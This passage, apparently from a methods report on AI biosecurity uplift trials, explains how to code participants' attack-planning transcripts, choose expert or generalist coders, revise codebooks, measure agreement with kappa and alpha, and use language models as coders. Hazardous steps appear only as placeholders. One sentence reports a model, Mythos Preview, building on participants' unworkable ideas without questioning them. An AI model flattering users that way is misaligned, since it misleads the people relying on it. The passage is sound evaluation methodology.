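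Results from later studies of checklists are mixed. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist was the least reliable of three formats, and its scores correlated only 0.14 with a knowledge test, compared with 0.27 for an overall rating. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* found that checklists and overall ratings worked about equally well in simulated paediatric emergencies, with agreement between raters above 0.9. A codebook is more like a checklist than an overall rating, so this second result is encouraging, though it came from carefully designed instruments and trained raters.

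There is less evidence about raters who are not experts. In *Successful implementation of a rater training program for medical students*, five students rated videos of simulated emergencies during a training course, and the principal investigator rated the same videos. Of 15 correlations between a student's ratings and the investigator's, five were weak, five moderate and five high. The students' ratings did not differ significantly from the investigator's, but this is weak evidence that the students were as good as the expert. Tests with only five students could miss a real difference, and two raters can give the same average mark while disagreeing about which performances were better.

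A direct comparison of experts and novices can also mislead if the groups differ in other ways. *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) compared the scores that six expert and six novice raters gave the same 12 students. All the experts came from a school in Calgary and all the novices from one in Edinburgh, so a difference between the groups could reflect the schools' standards rather than the raters' experience.

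Experts need training too. The raters in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* were anaesthesiologists with at least three years of practice after certification, but they still attended a two-day course and practised on videos for which a panel had agreed the correct ratings. They also learned about common errors such as the halo effect, in which one good feature raises the ratings for everything else. A biologist who joins an uplift study needs similar practice with the codebook, because professional knowledge does not cover how to tell a dead end from an abandoned but workable idea.

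### Experts and lay people reading AI output

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared clinically trained raters with lay raters. Two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults recruited online judged an AI model's replies to people in distress. One type of behaviour, labelled "Endorse", mainly meant agreeing with the user's account of what had happened or who was to blame. Mythos Preview did something similar when it elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

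By majority vote, the lay raters detected endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases (60 per cent) where both trained annotators had marked it. Where both annotators had marked it absent, the lay majority agreed 86 per cent of the time. Lay people therefore missed a good deal of endorsement, even when the researchers had asked them to look for it and both annotators agreed it was there. They also rated friend-style and therapist-style replies as almost equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorsed the user's account more often.

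The trained annotators also had trouble with endorsement. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with each other about endorsement (0.08), yet their average rating agreed with the annotators' average at 0.41. Averaging lay ratings reduces individual errors but can't correct errors that all the raters make.

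Nobody had trained Chi and colleagues' lay raters to use a codebook, so they were not generalists in the sense used here. The same was true of the 468 online workers who assessed 900 AI responses for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025). Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was low, with an alpha of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *HumanAgencyBench* suggests that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or time. Better pay and training could fix a lack of time and attention, but they would not give a generalist a biologist's expertise.

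*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) gives some indication of how well attentive coders can do without specialist knowledge. The study compared five political scientists who specialised in the subject of the texts, three attentive PhD students who did not, and online crowd workers. The texts were political documents, not AI conversations. A set of AI models had mostly agreed on how to label half of them and had split on the rest.

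| Agreement within each group | Texts the models labelled alike | Texts that split the models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

With only two labels to choose from, coders guessing at random would agree half the time. The specialists did little better than this on the hard texts. The students matched the specialists' level of agreement in both halves, which suggests that careful non-specialists can be good coders when the answer is in the text. But the coders were deciding questions such as whether a speech treated climate change as a security issue. They didn't have to judge whether a plan would work, where specialists should have a larger advantage. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because two coders can make the same mistake.

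### Who gets feedback on rare attacks?

An expert's opinion is worth more if the expert has had a chance to learn from mistakes. Kahneman had long studied flawed judgement and Klein skilled judgement, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting professional intuition. The situation has to contain reliable cues, and the person needs long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Intensive care nurses and firefighters often meet both conditions. Long-term political forecasters do not, and Kahneman and Klein cite research in which experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

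Judging attack plans falls between these examples. A laboratory biologist has seen many ordinary procedures fail, usually within days, and can probably recognise a technical step that won't work. A security professional gets similar feedback from testing defences. But neither is likely to have seen a whole attack plan carried out, and large biological attacks are so rare that nobody has much experience of them. Terrorism specialists can study past cases, but groups that gave up rarely leave records. Experts therefore get slow, incomplete feedback on their judgments of what a future attacker would choose. Kahneman and Klein mention a review that listed intelligence analysis among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly.

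Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. A microbiologist may likewise judge a laboratory step reliably but not how a small group would find money or avoid attention. Such people often can't tell where their skill ends, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. When coders disagree, researchers should therefore ask each one for a reason that somebody else can check, such as a published result or a line in the threat model, rather than side with the more confident coder.

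Most coders will get feedback only from other coders, so they will learn to agree with each other but not whether a plan would have worked. The problem is worse if they learned the subject from the same people. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) used three communication experts, one of whom had trained with another, and each made 1,050 annotations. They mostly agreed, but shared training could explain some of that agreement. A study that needs two biologists would do better to choose them from different laboratories.

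Researchers can give coders some feedback by including practice segments that show approaches to harmless technical problems, where the outcomes are known. A coder who can't tell which of those approaches failed is unlikely to do better with [STEP]. Good results would be a reason to trust the coder's technical judgements, but not their judgements about attackers.

### How each kind of coder goes wrong

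Experts tend to read more into a segment than the participant wrote. A novice may write "then do [STEP]" with no idea how to do it, and an expert who knows how may fill in the missing detail from their own knowledge and label the segment realistic planning. To prevent this, the codebook can require experts to point to the words that support a label and to note anything they had to add.

Expert knowledge can also cause the opposite error. An expert who knows that [OPTION A] is hopeless may see the participant's sensible check of its cost as a waste of time instead of realistic planning. Hiding the final plan from the coder doesn't remove this hindsight, because it comes from the coder's own knowledge.

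Generalists are less prone to both errors because they have only the text and the codebook. They are also cheaper and easier to recruit, so a study can assign several to each segment. Their main weakness is that they may mistake fluent writing for a workable plan, because they can't check the steps, quantities and caveats that make a long AI answer look competent.

This weakness can bias the comparison between arms. Suppose each arm contains 100 dead ends. In the control arm, where participants write rough notes, generalists recognise 80. In the treatment arm, where many dead ends are written in polished AI prose, they recognise only 60. The study would report that AI reduced dead ends by a quarter, although the true numbers were equal. Adding more generalists would not help, because the same polished prose would mislead them too.

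### Three ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts code everything | Someone with subject knowledge reads every segment | High cost, hindsight, and weak judgement outside the expert's field |
| Generalists code and refer hard segments to experts | Experts spend their time where the generalists are unsure | Convincing dead ends never reach an expert |
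| Experts write rules that generalists apply | Everyone applies the same standard, and others can inspect it | The rules don't cover a new idea, or leave out what experts know but can't easily explain |

Having experts code everything may be best for a small study with one narrow technical task. For a larger study it is expensive, and much of the money would pay experts to label greetings and questions about page layout.

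Referral is cheaper, but it relies on generalists to know when they are out of their depth. If a study contains *D* dead ends, generalists recognise a share *s* of them and refer a share *r* of the rest, the number that nobody catches is:

missed = *D* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*)

If there are 200 dead ends, *s* is 60 per cent and *r* is 50 per cent, 40 dead ends remain labelled as realistic planning. If the generalists find most of the other 80 convincing and refer only 10 per cent of them, 72 remain. Experts should therefore also code a random sample of the segments that generalists did not refer, taken from both arms. The sample would show how many dead ends the generalists miss and whether they miss more in one arm.

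Referral also doesn't guarantee an answer. Nakamura and colleagues' specialists disagreed much more often on the texts on which the AI models disagreed, as did the PhD students. At least two experts should therefore read each hard segment independently, and the study should record any disagreement that remains after they discuss it.

Some evidence supports having experts write the rules. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests. Researchers built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because the clinicians applied their own standards inconsistently. A written rule could bring a similar benefit. But the clinicians were judging many similar patients with a known diagnosis, whereas attack plans vary widely and have no known outcome.

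Experts may also struggle to write down what they know. In another of Kahneman and Klein's examples, nurses could detect infections in newborn babies before blood tests did, but at first could not explain how. Researchers found the signs by asking the nurses about specific cases. Experts who write a codebook from memory may leave out similar knowledge, so it is better to have them label real segments and explain each label.

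*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared codebooks that AI models used to label tutoring transcripts. When experts labelled disputed examples and gave reasons, models using the resulting codebook matched the experts' own agreed labels 64.9 per cent of the time. When experts answered general questions without seeing the transcripts, the best result was 60.5 per cent. A codebook that experts had revised over six months reached 57.8 per cent. These results don't justify dropping expert checks, because people may need different instructions than AI models do, and even with the best codebook the models were wrong about a third of the time.

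The most practical arrangement probably combines the second and third, but divides the work by type of judgement instead of by how hard a segment feels:

1. Before the trial, the study's designers list the special features of the exercise and take no further part in coding.
2. Generalists record what the participant was trying to do, and use the list to identify shortcuts.
3. Subject experts judge whether each option the participants pursued could work with the attacker's resources.
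4. Someone who studies past attackers decides whether a choice was out of character, and marks this as a low-confidence judgement.

The codebook's rules then determine the main code. If an expert finds that [OPTION A] can't work and a generalist has recorded that the participant was only checking its price, the segment counts as realistic planning. The expert never has to judge the participant's reasoning, which reduces the risk of hindsight bias.

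This arrangement also saves expert time. Thirty participants may pursue the same ten options between them, and the experts can judge each option once instead of every time it appears. But they need enough detail to notice when two versions of an option differ in a way that matters, since an option that fails in one plan may work in another.

### Hiding the arm and the score

Coders won't know a plan's score if they finish coding before seeing any grades. Hiding the arm from them is harder, because a chat with an AI model obviously comes from the treatment arm, and the reflections in the Scale AI and SecureBio study usually revealed the arm too.

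A medical study avoided a similar problem by changing what the raters saw. In *Development and Testing of Screen-Based and Psychometric Instruments for Assessing Resident Performance* (McNeer, Dudaryk and colleagues, 2016), 20 anaesthesia residents managed simulated emergencies by entering their actions on a screen. Two experts rated the residents from these entries alone, without knowing the residents' identities or experimental conditions.

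An uplift study could do something similar for the technical judgement. A generalist would summarise each option in a fixed format, such as "uses [OPTION B] for [STEP 1], with [RESOURCE] bought at the market price", and the expert would judge it without seeing a conversation. The format would also remove polished AI prose that might impress a reader. But the generalist would know which arm each option came from and might describe one arm's ideas more generously, so a second person should check a sample of summaries against the transcripts. Coders would still need the original text to code how participants used the AI.

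To test whether blinding worked, researchers can ask coders to guess which arm each transcript came from. In a study by Chi and colleagues, lay raters guessed which of three personas had written a reply and were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. If coders guess the arm much better than chance, researchers should report this and check whether the labels differ between coders who guessed correctly and those who didn't.

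### Independence and access

A developer has an interest in the labels when its own staff code its trial. Calling a segment a shortcut discounts the marks it earned, and calling it a dead end makes the AI's help look less useful. Employees who want to release a model have reason to favour both labels, while those who want to demonstrate a danger have reason to favour "realistic planning". These motives can affect even honest coders, because ambiguous segments can reasonably be labelled in more than one way.

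OpenAI and Anthropic hired consultancies to grade participants' written work, and it would make sense to have outsiders code transcripts too. A contractor is only partly independent, however, since the developer pays it and may hire it again. Some academic studies also lacked independent coders. Nakamura and colleagues were themselves the three PhD students who coded in their comparison, and the experts in the empathy study were among its authors. Both groups knew what their studies were testing. Chi and colleagues instead recruited annotators who did not know which persona had written each reply.

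If a developer must use its own staff, it can finalize the codebook and the list of special features before anyone sees the scores. An outside coder can then label a random sample without seeing the staff's labels, and the developer can publish both sets of counts. The developer should also state who employed the coders.

Independent coding is harder to arrange when transcripts contain hazardous detail, particularly if the trial used models without safeguards. Restricting access to a few vetted people is sensible, but those people often work for the developer. Independent experts could instead read the transcripts on the developer's secure computers, without taking copies. Generalists can do most of their work on redacted versions with placeholders such as [STEP]. Someone with subject knowledge has to choose what to remove, and a cautious redactor may delete the detail that makes an option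 unworkable. Experts therefore need the full text or a summary that keeps that detail.

The experts' judgements need protection as well. A list of which options would work and which would fail could be more useful to an attacker than any single transcript, because the attacker could skip the options that would fail. Researchers can publish the rules and the number of segments that received each code while keeping that list under the study's tightest restrictions.

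## How is a codebook revised, and how much agreement is enough?

The first version of a codebook will contain rules that two careful people read differently. Researchers can find and rewrite those rules by having coders label the same segments separately and then comparing the labels. The comparison also gives them a figure for agreement, which readers will use to judge how far to trust the labels. This figure is easy to misread when a code is rare.

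### From first draft to frozen codebook

Revision usually goes through these steps:

1. The researchers draft codes from the threat model and from the transcripts of a pilot.
2. At least two coders label the same segments without consulting each other.
3. The coders write down a reason for every label they dispute, and the researchers sort the disagreements by cause.
4. The researchers revise the rules, and the coders test them on transcripts they have not seen.
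5. Once a fresh test calls for no more changes, the researchers freeze the codebook.
6. The coders relabel whatever they labelled under an earlier version, without looking at the old labels.

*An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab* (2025), a guide to building coding schemes for text, similarly puts testing and reviewing disagreements before applying the scheme to the full dataset.

The fourth step needs fresh transcripts because coders remember the old ones. Two coders who have argued about a segment for half an hour will label it the same way next time, even if the new rule is as vague as the old one.

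The first step needs pilot transcripts because a threat model describes an attacker and can't predict everything participants will type. Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, started from real queries when it classified what scientists ask its research assistant, Asta. For *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) read queries, had an AI model propose further labels, and merged the labels by hand "until convergence". They ended with 16 intents, such as looking for a research gap, 7 styles of phrasing, and 6 kinds of search criteria. Reading the queries also revealed habits that Asta's designers had not expected, such as pasting in a table and expecting the tool to fill it (Ai2, *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, 2026).

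Convergence is a reasonable point to stop adding labels, but two people can still apply a settled list differently, so an uplift study also needs to measure agreement between coders. The description of how Haddad and colleagues built their list includes no figure for agreement.

Ai2 also allows one query to have several intent labels. That suits a survey of what people want, but each segment of attack planning should receive only one main code so that the codes' shares sum to 100%.

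### Three versions of "dead end"

MacQueen and colleagues (1998), in *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis*, divide a codebook entry into six parts: the code's name, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples. A team that begins with only a name and a brief definition will soon find out why it needs the others. Suppose its first version reads:

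Version 1: A dead end is an idea that does not work.

Two coders read an episode in which the participant asks whether [OPTION A] fits the budget, learns that it does not, and drops it. One coder labels the episode a dead end because the option failed. The other chooses realistic planning because the participant found out what they needed to know. Both have followed the rule, which doesn't specify whether the "idea" is the option or the participant's line of work. The researchers rewrite it:

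Version 2 defines a dead end as a line of work that the participant pursued in earnest but that did not advance the plan. The code does not apply to a check that answered the participant's question.

This settles the first dispute, but the fresh transcripts contain another. A participant spends an hour on [OPTION C], which is sound, and abandons it because the AI wrongly says that it can't work. The hour did not advance the plan, so under Version 2 it is a dead end. A coder who knows the subject objects that there was nothing wrong with the idea. To meet this objection, Version 3 replaces "did not" with "could not" and fills in all six parts:

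| Part | Version 3 |
|---|---|
| Name | Dead end |
| Brief definition | Earnest work that could not advance the plan |
| Full definition | A line of work that the participant pursued in earnest but that could not advance the plan, given the resources that the threat model allows the attacker |
| When to use it | The participant tried to make an option work, and more effort would not have helped |
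| When not to use it | A check that answered the participant's question; a workable idea that the participant dropped for any reason; a step that earned credit only through a feature of the exercise |
| Examples | Use it for nine exchanges spent designing [STEP 1] around [OPTION B], which cannot work. Do not use it for the hour spent on [OPTION C]. |

Agreement could easily fall between Version 2 and Version 3, because coders could apply Version 2 by checking whether the work had changed the plan, whereas Version 3 requires them to judge whether the option could have worked. Version 3 is still the better rule because Version 2 measured the wrong thing, but researchers who choose the wording that produces the most agreement would have kept Version 2.

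### Sorting disagreements by cause

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | The coders quote the same rule but read it differently | Rewrite the rule and add the segment as an example |
| Missing knowledge | One coder relies on a fact that the other does not know | Ask a subject expert, or settle the point in the threat model |
| Ambiguous text | The record fits two accounts of what the participant was doing | Use "cannot be determined" |
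| Real dispute | The coders accept the same rule, facts and reading, but differ on whether the step could work | Keep both judgements |

This sorting depends on the coders' written reasons, so coders should finish writing them before they talk to each other. Afterward, they may remember a real dispute as a misunderstanding.

Rewriting the rule after every disagreement would be a mistake. Suppose two biologists can't agree whether [OPTION D] would work, because nobody has tried it. The researchers could end the argument by ruling that any untried option counts as a dead end. Agreement would rise, but they would be treating untried methods of attack as harmless just because they were new.

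Real disputes can be hard to tell from careless coding, but it helps to test both stability and replicability. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a coding program, distinguishes stability (whether a coder repeats the same labels on the same document) from replicability (whether different coders reach the same labels from the same instructions). If two experts each repeat their own labels a month later but still differ from each other, they probably hold different views or understand the rule differently. If neither can repeat their own labels, the more likely causes are inattention and a vague rule.

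Krippendorff's guide also describes accuracy, which is agreement with a trusted standard. Attack plans have hardly any such standard, so studies rely on replicability.

### Why revision should end before the results are known

Suppose each arm of a trial contains 100 episodes, and 20 in each arm are clear dead ends. Another 12 in the treatment arm and 4 in the control arm are borderline, because the option could have worked only with a lot of luck. If the codebook counts these long shots as dead ends, the totals are 32 and 24, and the AI appears to lead people into dead ends. If it doesn't, both totals are 20. Either rule is defensible, so anyone who knows these counts when choosing the rule can determine the result, perhaps without realising it.

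Knowing the plans' scores creates a similar temptation, because a rule that labels the worst teams' work as dead ends will look like a good rule. Freezing the codebook removes both temptations. It is also more reliable than hiding the study arm from coders, who can often guess it from the transcript.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives a more technical reason for separating the two stages. If researchers write their codes after reading a trial's texts, one participant's label depends partly on what the others wrote, and so on which arms they were randomly assigned to. The codes may also fit quirks of those texts and produce a difference that would not appear in another sample. The paper recommends dividing the texts at random, writing the codebook from one part, and estimating effects only from the rest. It doesn't recommend fixing every code before reading any texts,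 because researchers would then miss important concepts.

Discarding data makes a small trial less precise. If a study with 40 participants drops half of them, its margin of error grows by about 41 per cent, and dropping eight adds about 12 per cent. Using separate pilot participants avoids this loss, provided the pilot task resembles the real one. Researchers who have no pilot should set aside whole participants rather than scattered segments, because segments from the same person are too similar to treat as independent.

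For the same reason, transcripts that shaped the rules don't belong in the main comparison between arms, even after coders relabel them in the sixth step. The relabelled transcripts can serve as training examples instead.

### Preregistration and late discoveries

To preregister a study is to deposit a dated plan before seeing the results, so that readers can compare what the researchers intended with what they did. For coded transcripts, the plan can include:

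- the frozen codebook, the list of the exercise's special features, and the rule for dividing records into segments
- who will code, and how many segments at least two people will label
- the agreement statistic, the minimum for each code, and what happens to a code that falls short
- how the coders will settle disputes
- the comparisons between arms that the study will treat as its main results

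If the codebook isn't ready when the trial starts, the researchers can register the procedure first and add the codebook before anyone links labels to arms or scores. Codebooks for attack planning may contain examples too hazardous to publish, in which case the researchers can publish a redacted version with a cryptographic hash of the full one. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing the file changes the string, so an inspector with the full codebook could confirm that nobody had edited it.

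A strategy that first appears after the freeze usually needs no new code. If a participant tries an option nobody considered in the pilot, the expert judges whether it could work, and the existing rules determine the label. An unlisted loophole still meets the definition of a shortcut, so the coder records it. Someone then searches the other transcripts for it, since coders may have missed it while it was unlisted.

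Segments that the rules don't cover are difficult to code. Krippendorff advises using codes that coders add themselves only as suggestions for improving the instructions for later coding. This is right for the main analysis, but it could leave out the most inventive plan in the study. Coders can label such a segment "cannot be determined" and mark it as a new case. After the coders finish, but before the researchers see study arms or scores, the researchers can write an extra rule, have the coders apply it to every relevant segment in both arms, and report the results with and without it.

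### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of segments to which both coders gave the same label. But two people who label at random will sometimes match, and they will match very often if both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matching labels. Pₑ is the share that would match by chance if each coder used each label as often as they did but assigned the labels to segments at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

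Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 segments is a scenario-specific shortcut:

| | B: shortcut | B: not a shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shortcut | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A: not a shortcut | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The coders agree on 92 of the 100 segments, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.92. Each calls 8 per cent of segments shortcuts, so by chance they would both say "shortcut" 0.08 × 0.08 of the time and both say "not a shortcut" 0.92 × 0.92 of the time. Adding these gives an expected chance agreement, Pₑ, of 0.853. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. Despite agreeing on 92 per cent of segments, the coders have achieved less than half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

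Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version for two coders and a yes-or-no code:

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o / (n₀ × n₁)

Here *n* is the total number of labels, *o* is the number of segments on which the coders differ, and *n₀* and *n₁* are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels. The 100 segments have 200 labels, of which 184 are "no" and 16 are "yes", and the coders differ on 8 segments. Alpha is therefore 1 − (199 × 8) / (184 × 16), which is also about 0.46.

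Alpha works with any number of coders, with labels on an ordered scale, and when some coders have skipped some segments. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, propose it as the standard measure for these reasons and because they see a flaw in kappa. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each label, so coders who use a label at very different rates can get a higher kappa than coders who use it equally often.

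That happens here if A called all eight disputed segments shortcuts. A then has 12 shortcuts and B has 4, and kappa rises to 0.47 while alpha stays at 0.46. The objection is sound, but the difference is negligible here. It matters more that A seems to be using a looser rule than B, which neither coefficient shows. Researchers should publish the two-by-two table for each code so that readers can see such patterns.

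### Why rare codes need their own figures

The same 92 per cent agreement can come from very different sets of labels. In each row of the next table, the coders differ on eight segments, and each coder is alone in saying "shortcut" on four of them:

| Both say "shortcut" | Both say "not a shortcut" | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
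| 4 | 88 | 92% | 0.46 | 0.91 | 50% |
| 0 | 92 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0% |

Positive agreement is the share of "shortcut" labels that the other coder matched. If both coders say "shortcut" for *a* segments, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one or the other marked, it is:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

For the worked case this is 8/16, or 50 per cent. When one coder found a shortcut, the other disagreed half the time.

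Statisticians often call high agreement with low kappa a paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case like the last row, with high agreement and negative kappa. Some prefer another coefficient, AC1, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found to be little affected by how common a label is. But AC1 is misleading here. Because the coders agree on so many segments that obviously aren't shortcuts, it stays at 0.91 even when they never agree on a single shortcut. Kappa shows this problem better, and positive agreement is easier to explain to a reader than either.

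Kappa can also be undefined. If neither coder finds any shortcuts, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a medical review in which some pairs of reviewers agreed perfectly because they rejected every article in a small batch.

A single kappa for the whole codebook can hide a weak code. Suppose that, of the 88 segments both coders rejected as shortcuts, both called 50 realistic planning and 38 dead ends, and that all eight disputes are between shortcuts and realistic planning. Kappa is then 0.86 over the three codes together but still 0.46 for shortcuts alone. *Measuring agreement among several raters* therefore advises researchers to calculate and check kappa for each category.

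Even the separate figure is imprecise when it comes from so few cases. Kappa would have been 0.55 if the coders had agreed on one more of these shortcuts, and 0.35 if they had agreed on one fewer. An approximate 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, a range that includes both very poor and very good agreement.

The remedy is to double-code more of the segments that are likely to be shortcuts. Suppose A labels all 1,000 segments and marks 80 as shortcuts. B then labels those 80 and a random 92 of the other 920, in mixed order and without seeing A's labels. B agrees with 40 of the 80 and finds 4 shortcuts among the 92. Each of the 92 stands for ten segments, so those 4 represent about 40 that A didn't mark. The estimated counts for the whole study are therefore ten times those in the worked case, and the estimated positive agreement is 50 per cent. B labels 172 segments, including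 all 80 that A marked. A random sample of that size would include only about 14 of them.

Hayes and Krippendorff say that the segments used to test agreement should be at least approximately a random sample of the whole. Multiplying by ten reconciles deliberate sampling with that condition. Without the multiplication, positive agreement would be 65 per cent. If B had checked only the 80, nobody would have learned how many shortcuts A overlooked.

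### Are there good thresholds?

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), who acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", and anything higher as "almost perfect". Content analysts often ask for an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. None of these figures is based on evidence about how much error a particular study can tolerate.

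The Landis and Koch bands for kappa also don't correspond to any fixed level of coder skill. Suppose every coder chooses the right label 85 per cent of the time and the errors are random. The expected kappa is 0.49 with two equally common codes, 0.66 with five equally common codes, and 0.22 with two codes when one applies to only 8 per cent of segments. The same coders' agreement is therefore moderate, substantial or fair on this scale, depending on the codebook and the material.

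*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* calls the size of a good kappa a "difficult question", because the answer depends on how people will use the judgements. In the worked case, both coders found the same 4 shortcuts, and 12 were found by at least one coder. A range of 4 to 12 per cent is good enough for a study that claims only that shortcuts were a small part of the work, but far too wide for one that claims AI doubled the number of shortcuts.

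Researchers can also calculate how coding errors would affect a comparison between arms. If coders are right 85 per cent of the time in both arms, a code that truly applies to a share *p* of segments will appear in 0.15 + 0.7*p* of them. A real gap of 20 percentage points therefore shrinks to 14. Since polished AI prose may cause more errors in the treatment arm, someone who isn't coding should calculate agreement for each arm separately.

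Researchers should compare their chosen minimum with the whole range of plausible values for agreement. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, and alpha was 0.76 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The true value had about a 1 per cent chance of being below 0.70 and about a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.80. Researchers also need to report every round of testing. If a poor codebook has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one of five.

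### A kappa of 0.96

*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement than most studies of attack planning could expect. The researchers showed 44 Reddit users illustrated stories about a tool that estimates how easily strangers could identify the writer of a post. The participants wrote 132 reflections on five designs for presenting the estimate. Two researchers coded the reflections without knowing which design each one concerned. They began with 80 codes and reduced them to 18 themes and 65 sub-themes. They then independently coded the same 24 randomly chosen reflections, reached a kappa of 0.96, and divided the other 108 between them.

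Hiding the design was a sensible and easy precaution, but an imperfect one. One participant mentioned that the tool had given a "moderate" rating, which points to the design with three risk levels.

The kappa is impressive, but it is weak evidence about rare sub-themes and about coders outside the team. Six of the 132 reflections described a character who felt relieved, so a random 24 would contain about one of them, which is too few to show whether coders recognise relief reliably. The same must be true of other rare sub-themes. The two coders had also written the codebook together. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* distinguishes agreement within the team that developed a codebook from agreement among coders who had no part in it. Two people who have spent weeks discussing codes share a good deal that they never wrote down. If they had already discussed some of the 24 reflections,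 remembering those discussions would have raised the kappa further.

Krsek and colleagues were exploring reactions to early designs, so none of this casts doubt on their findings. For an uplift study whose results could affect whether a developer releases a model, the better test is to give the frozen codebook to a coder who has never met the team. Krippendorff's guide has a similar requirement that coders work alone from the written instructions and receive training that others could repeat.

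### What consensus hides

The reported agreement figure should come from the labels coders assigned before discussing their disagreements. Many teams keep only the labels agreed on in discussion, but that agreement is not evidence that the coders would have agreed independently, and Krippendorff warns that it makes data look more replicable than they are. Discussion is still a good way to catch slips, and some analyses need a single label per segment.

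The original labels also show how much the results depend on the disputed cases. In the worked case, the coders might discuss their eight disputes and accept four as shortcuts, for a total of eight. A reader who sees only that total can't know that it could have been anything from 4 to 12. Discussion may also push judgements in one direction, as it seems to have done at RAND, where scores fell by more than half a point on average. Researchers should therefore keep the original labels and repeat the main comparison with each coder's set.

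Some disagreements should remain after discussion. Two competent biologists may disagree about whether [OPTION D] would work because the evidence doesn't settle it. Choosing one label then overstates the experts' certainty. It can also reverse the practical conclusion, because a plan with a one-in-three chance of working is a serious danger but would be labeled unworkable by majority vote.

For questions like this, the researchers can ask each expert how likely the option is to work, or have them choose a point on a short scale from "almost certainly not" to "almost certainly". Experts who disagree when they must choose between two labels may give similar ratings. Measured agreement can also depend a lot on whether the calculation takes the order of the points into account. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, raters used four ordered points and usually differed by only one when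 they disagreed. Alpha is 0.48 when the points are treated as unrelated categories and 0.76 when their order is taken into account.

Experts still need good rules when they rate on a scale, because those who picture different attackers will give different answers. They should first agree on the attacker's resources and on what the participant proposed. Any remaining spread in their ratings is information about the plan, and researchers should report it next to the main code.

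## Can a language model do the coding?

The last section recommended giving the frozen codebook to a coder who has never met the team that wrote it. A language model meets that condition and can label far more segments than people could read. In recent tests on ordinary text, the best models did about as well as trained people. However, nobody appears to have published such a test on attack planning. A model's errors are also often biased in the same direction, so labelling more segments doesn't average them out. Researchers therefore still need human labels for some segments, to measure the model's errors and correct for them.

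### Setting up the coder

1. Put the frozen codebook, the threat model and the list of the exercise's special features in the prompt.
2. Give the model a whole episode, with any earlier episode it depends on.
3. Require an answer in a fixed format, with words quoted from the transcript.
4. Run each segment several times, and repeat some runs with the instructions reworded.
5. Compare the labels with those of human coders on segments that played no part in writing the prompt.

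For the nine exchanges about [OPTION B] in the invented transcript, the answer might look like this:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Main code | Dead end |
| Quoted evidence | [PARTICIPANT'S WORDS ABOUT OPTION B] |
| Fact relied on | The experts' list, which rules out [OPTION B] for [STEP 1] |
| Special feature of the exercise | None |
| Second choice | Realistic planning |

Software can check that the quoted words occur in the transcript, and a person can then check whether they support the label. The model's stated reason for the label deserves less trust. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested a procedure for coding transcripts, treats such reasons as useful to reviewers but not as guaranteed accounts of how the model reached its label.

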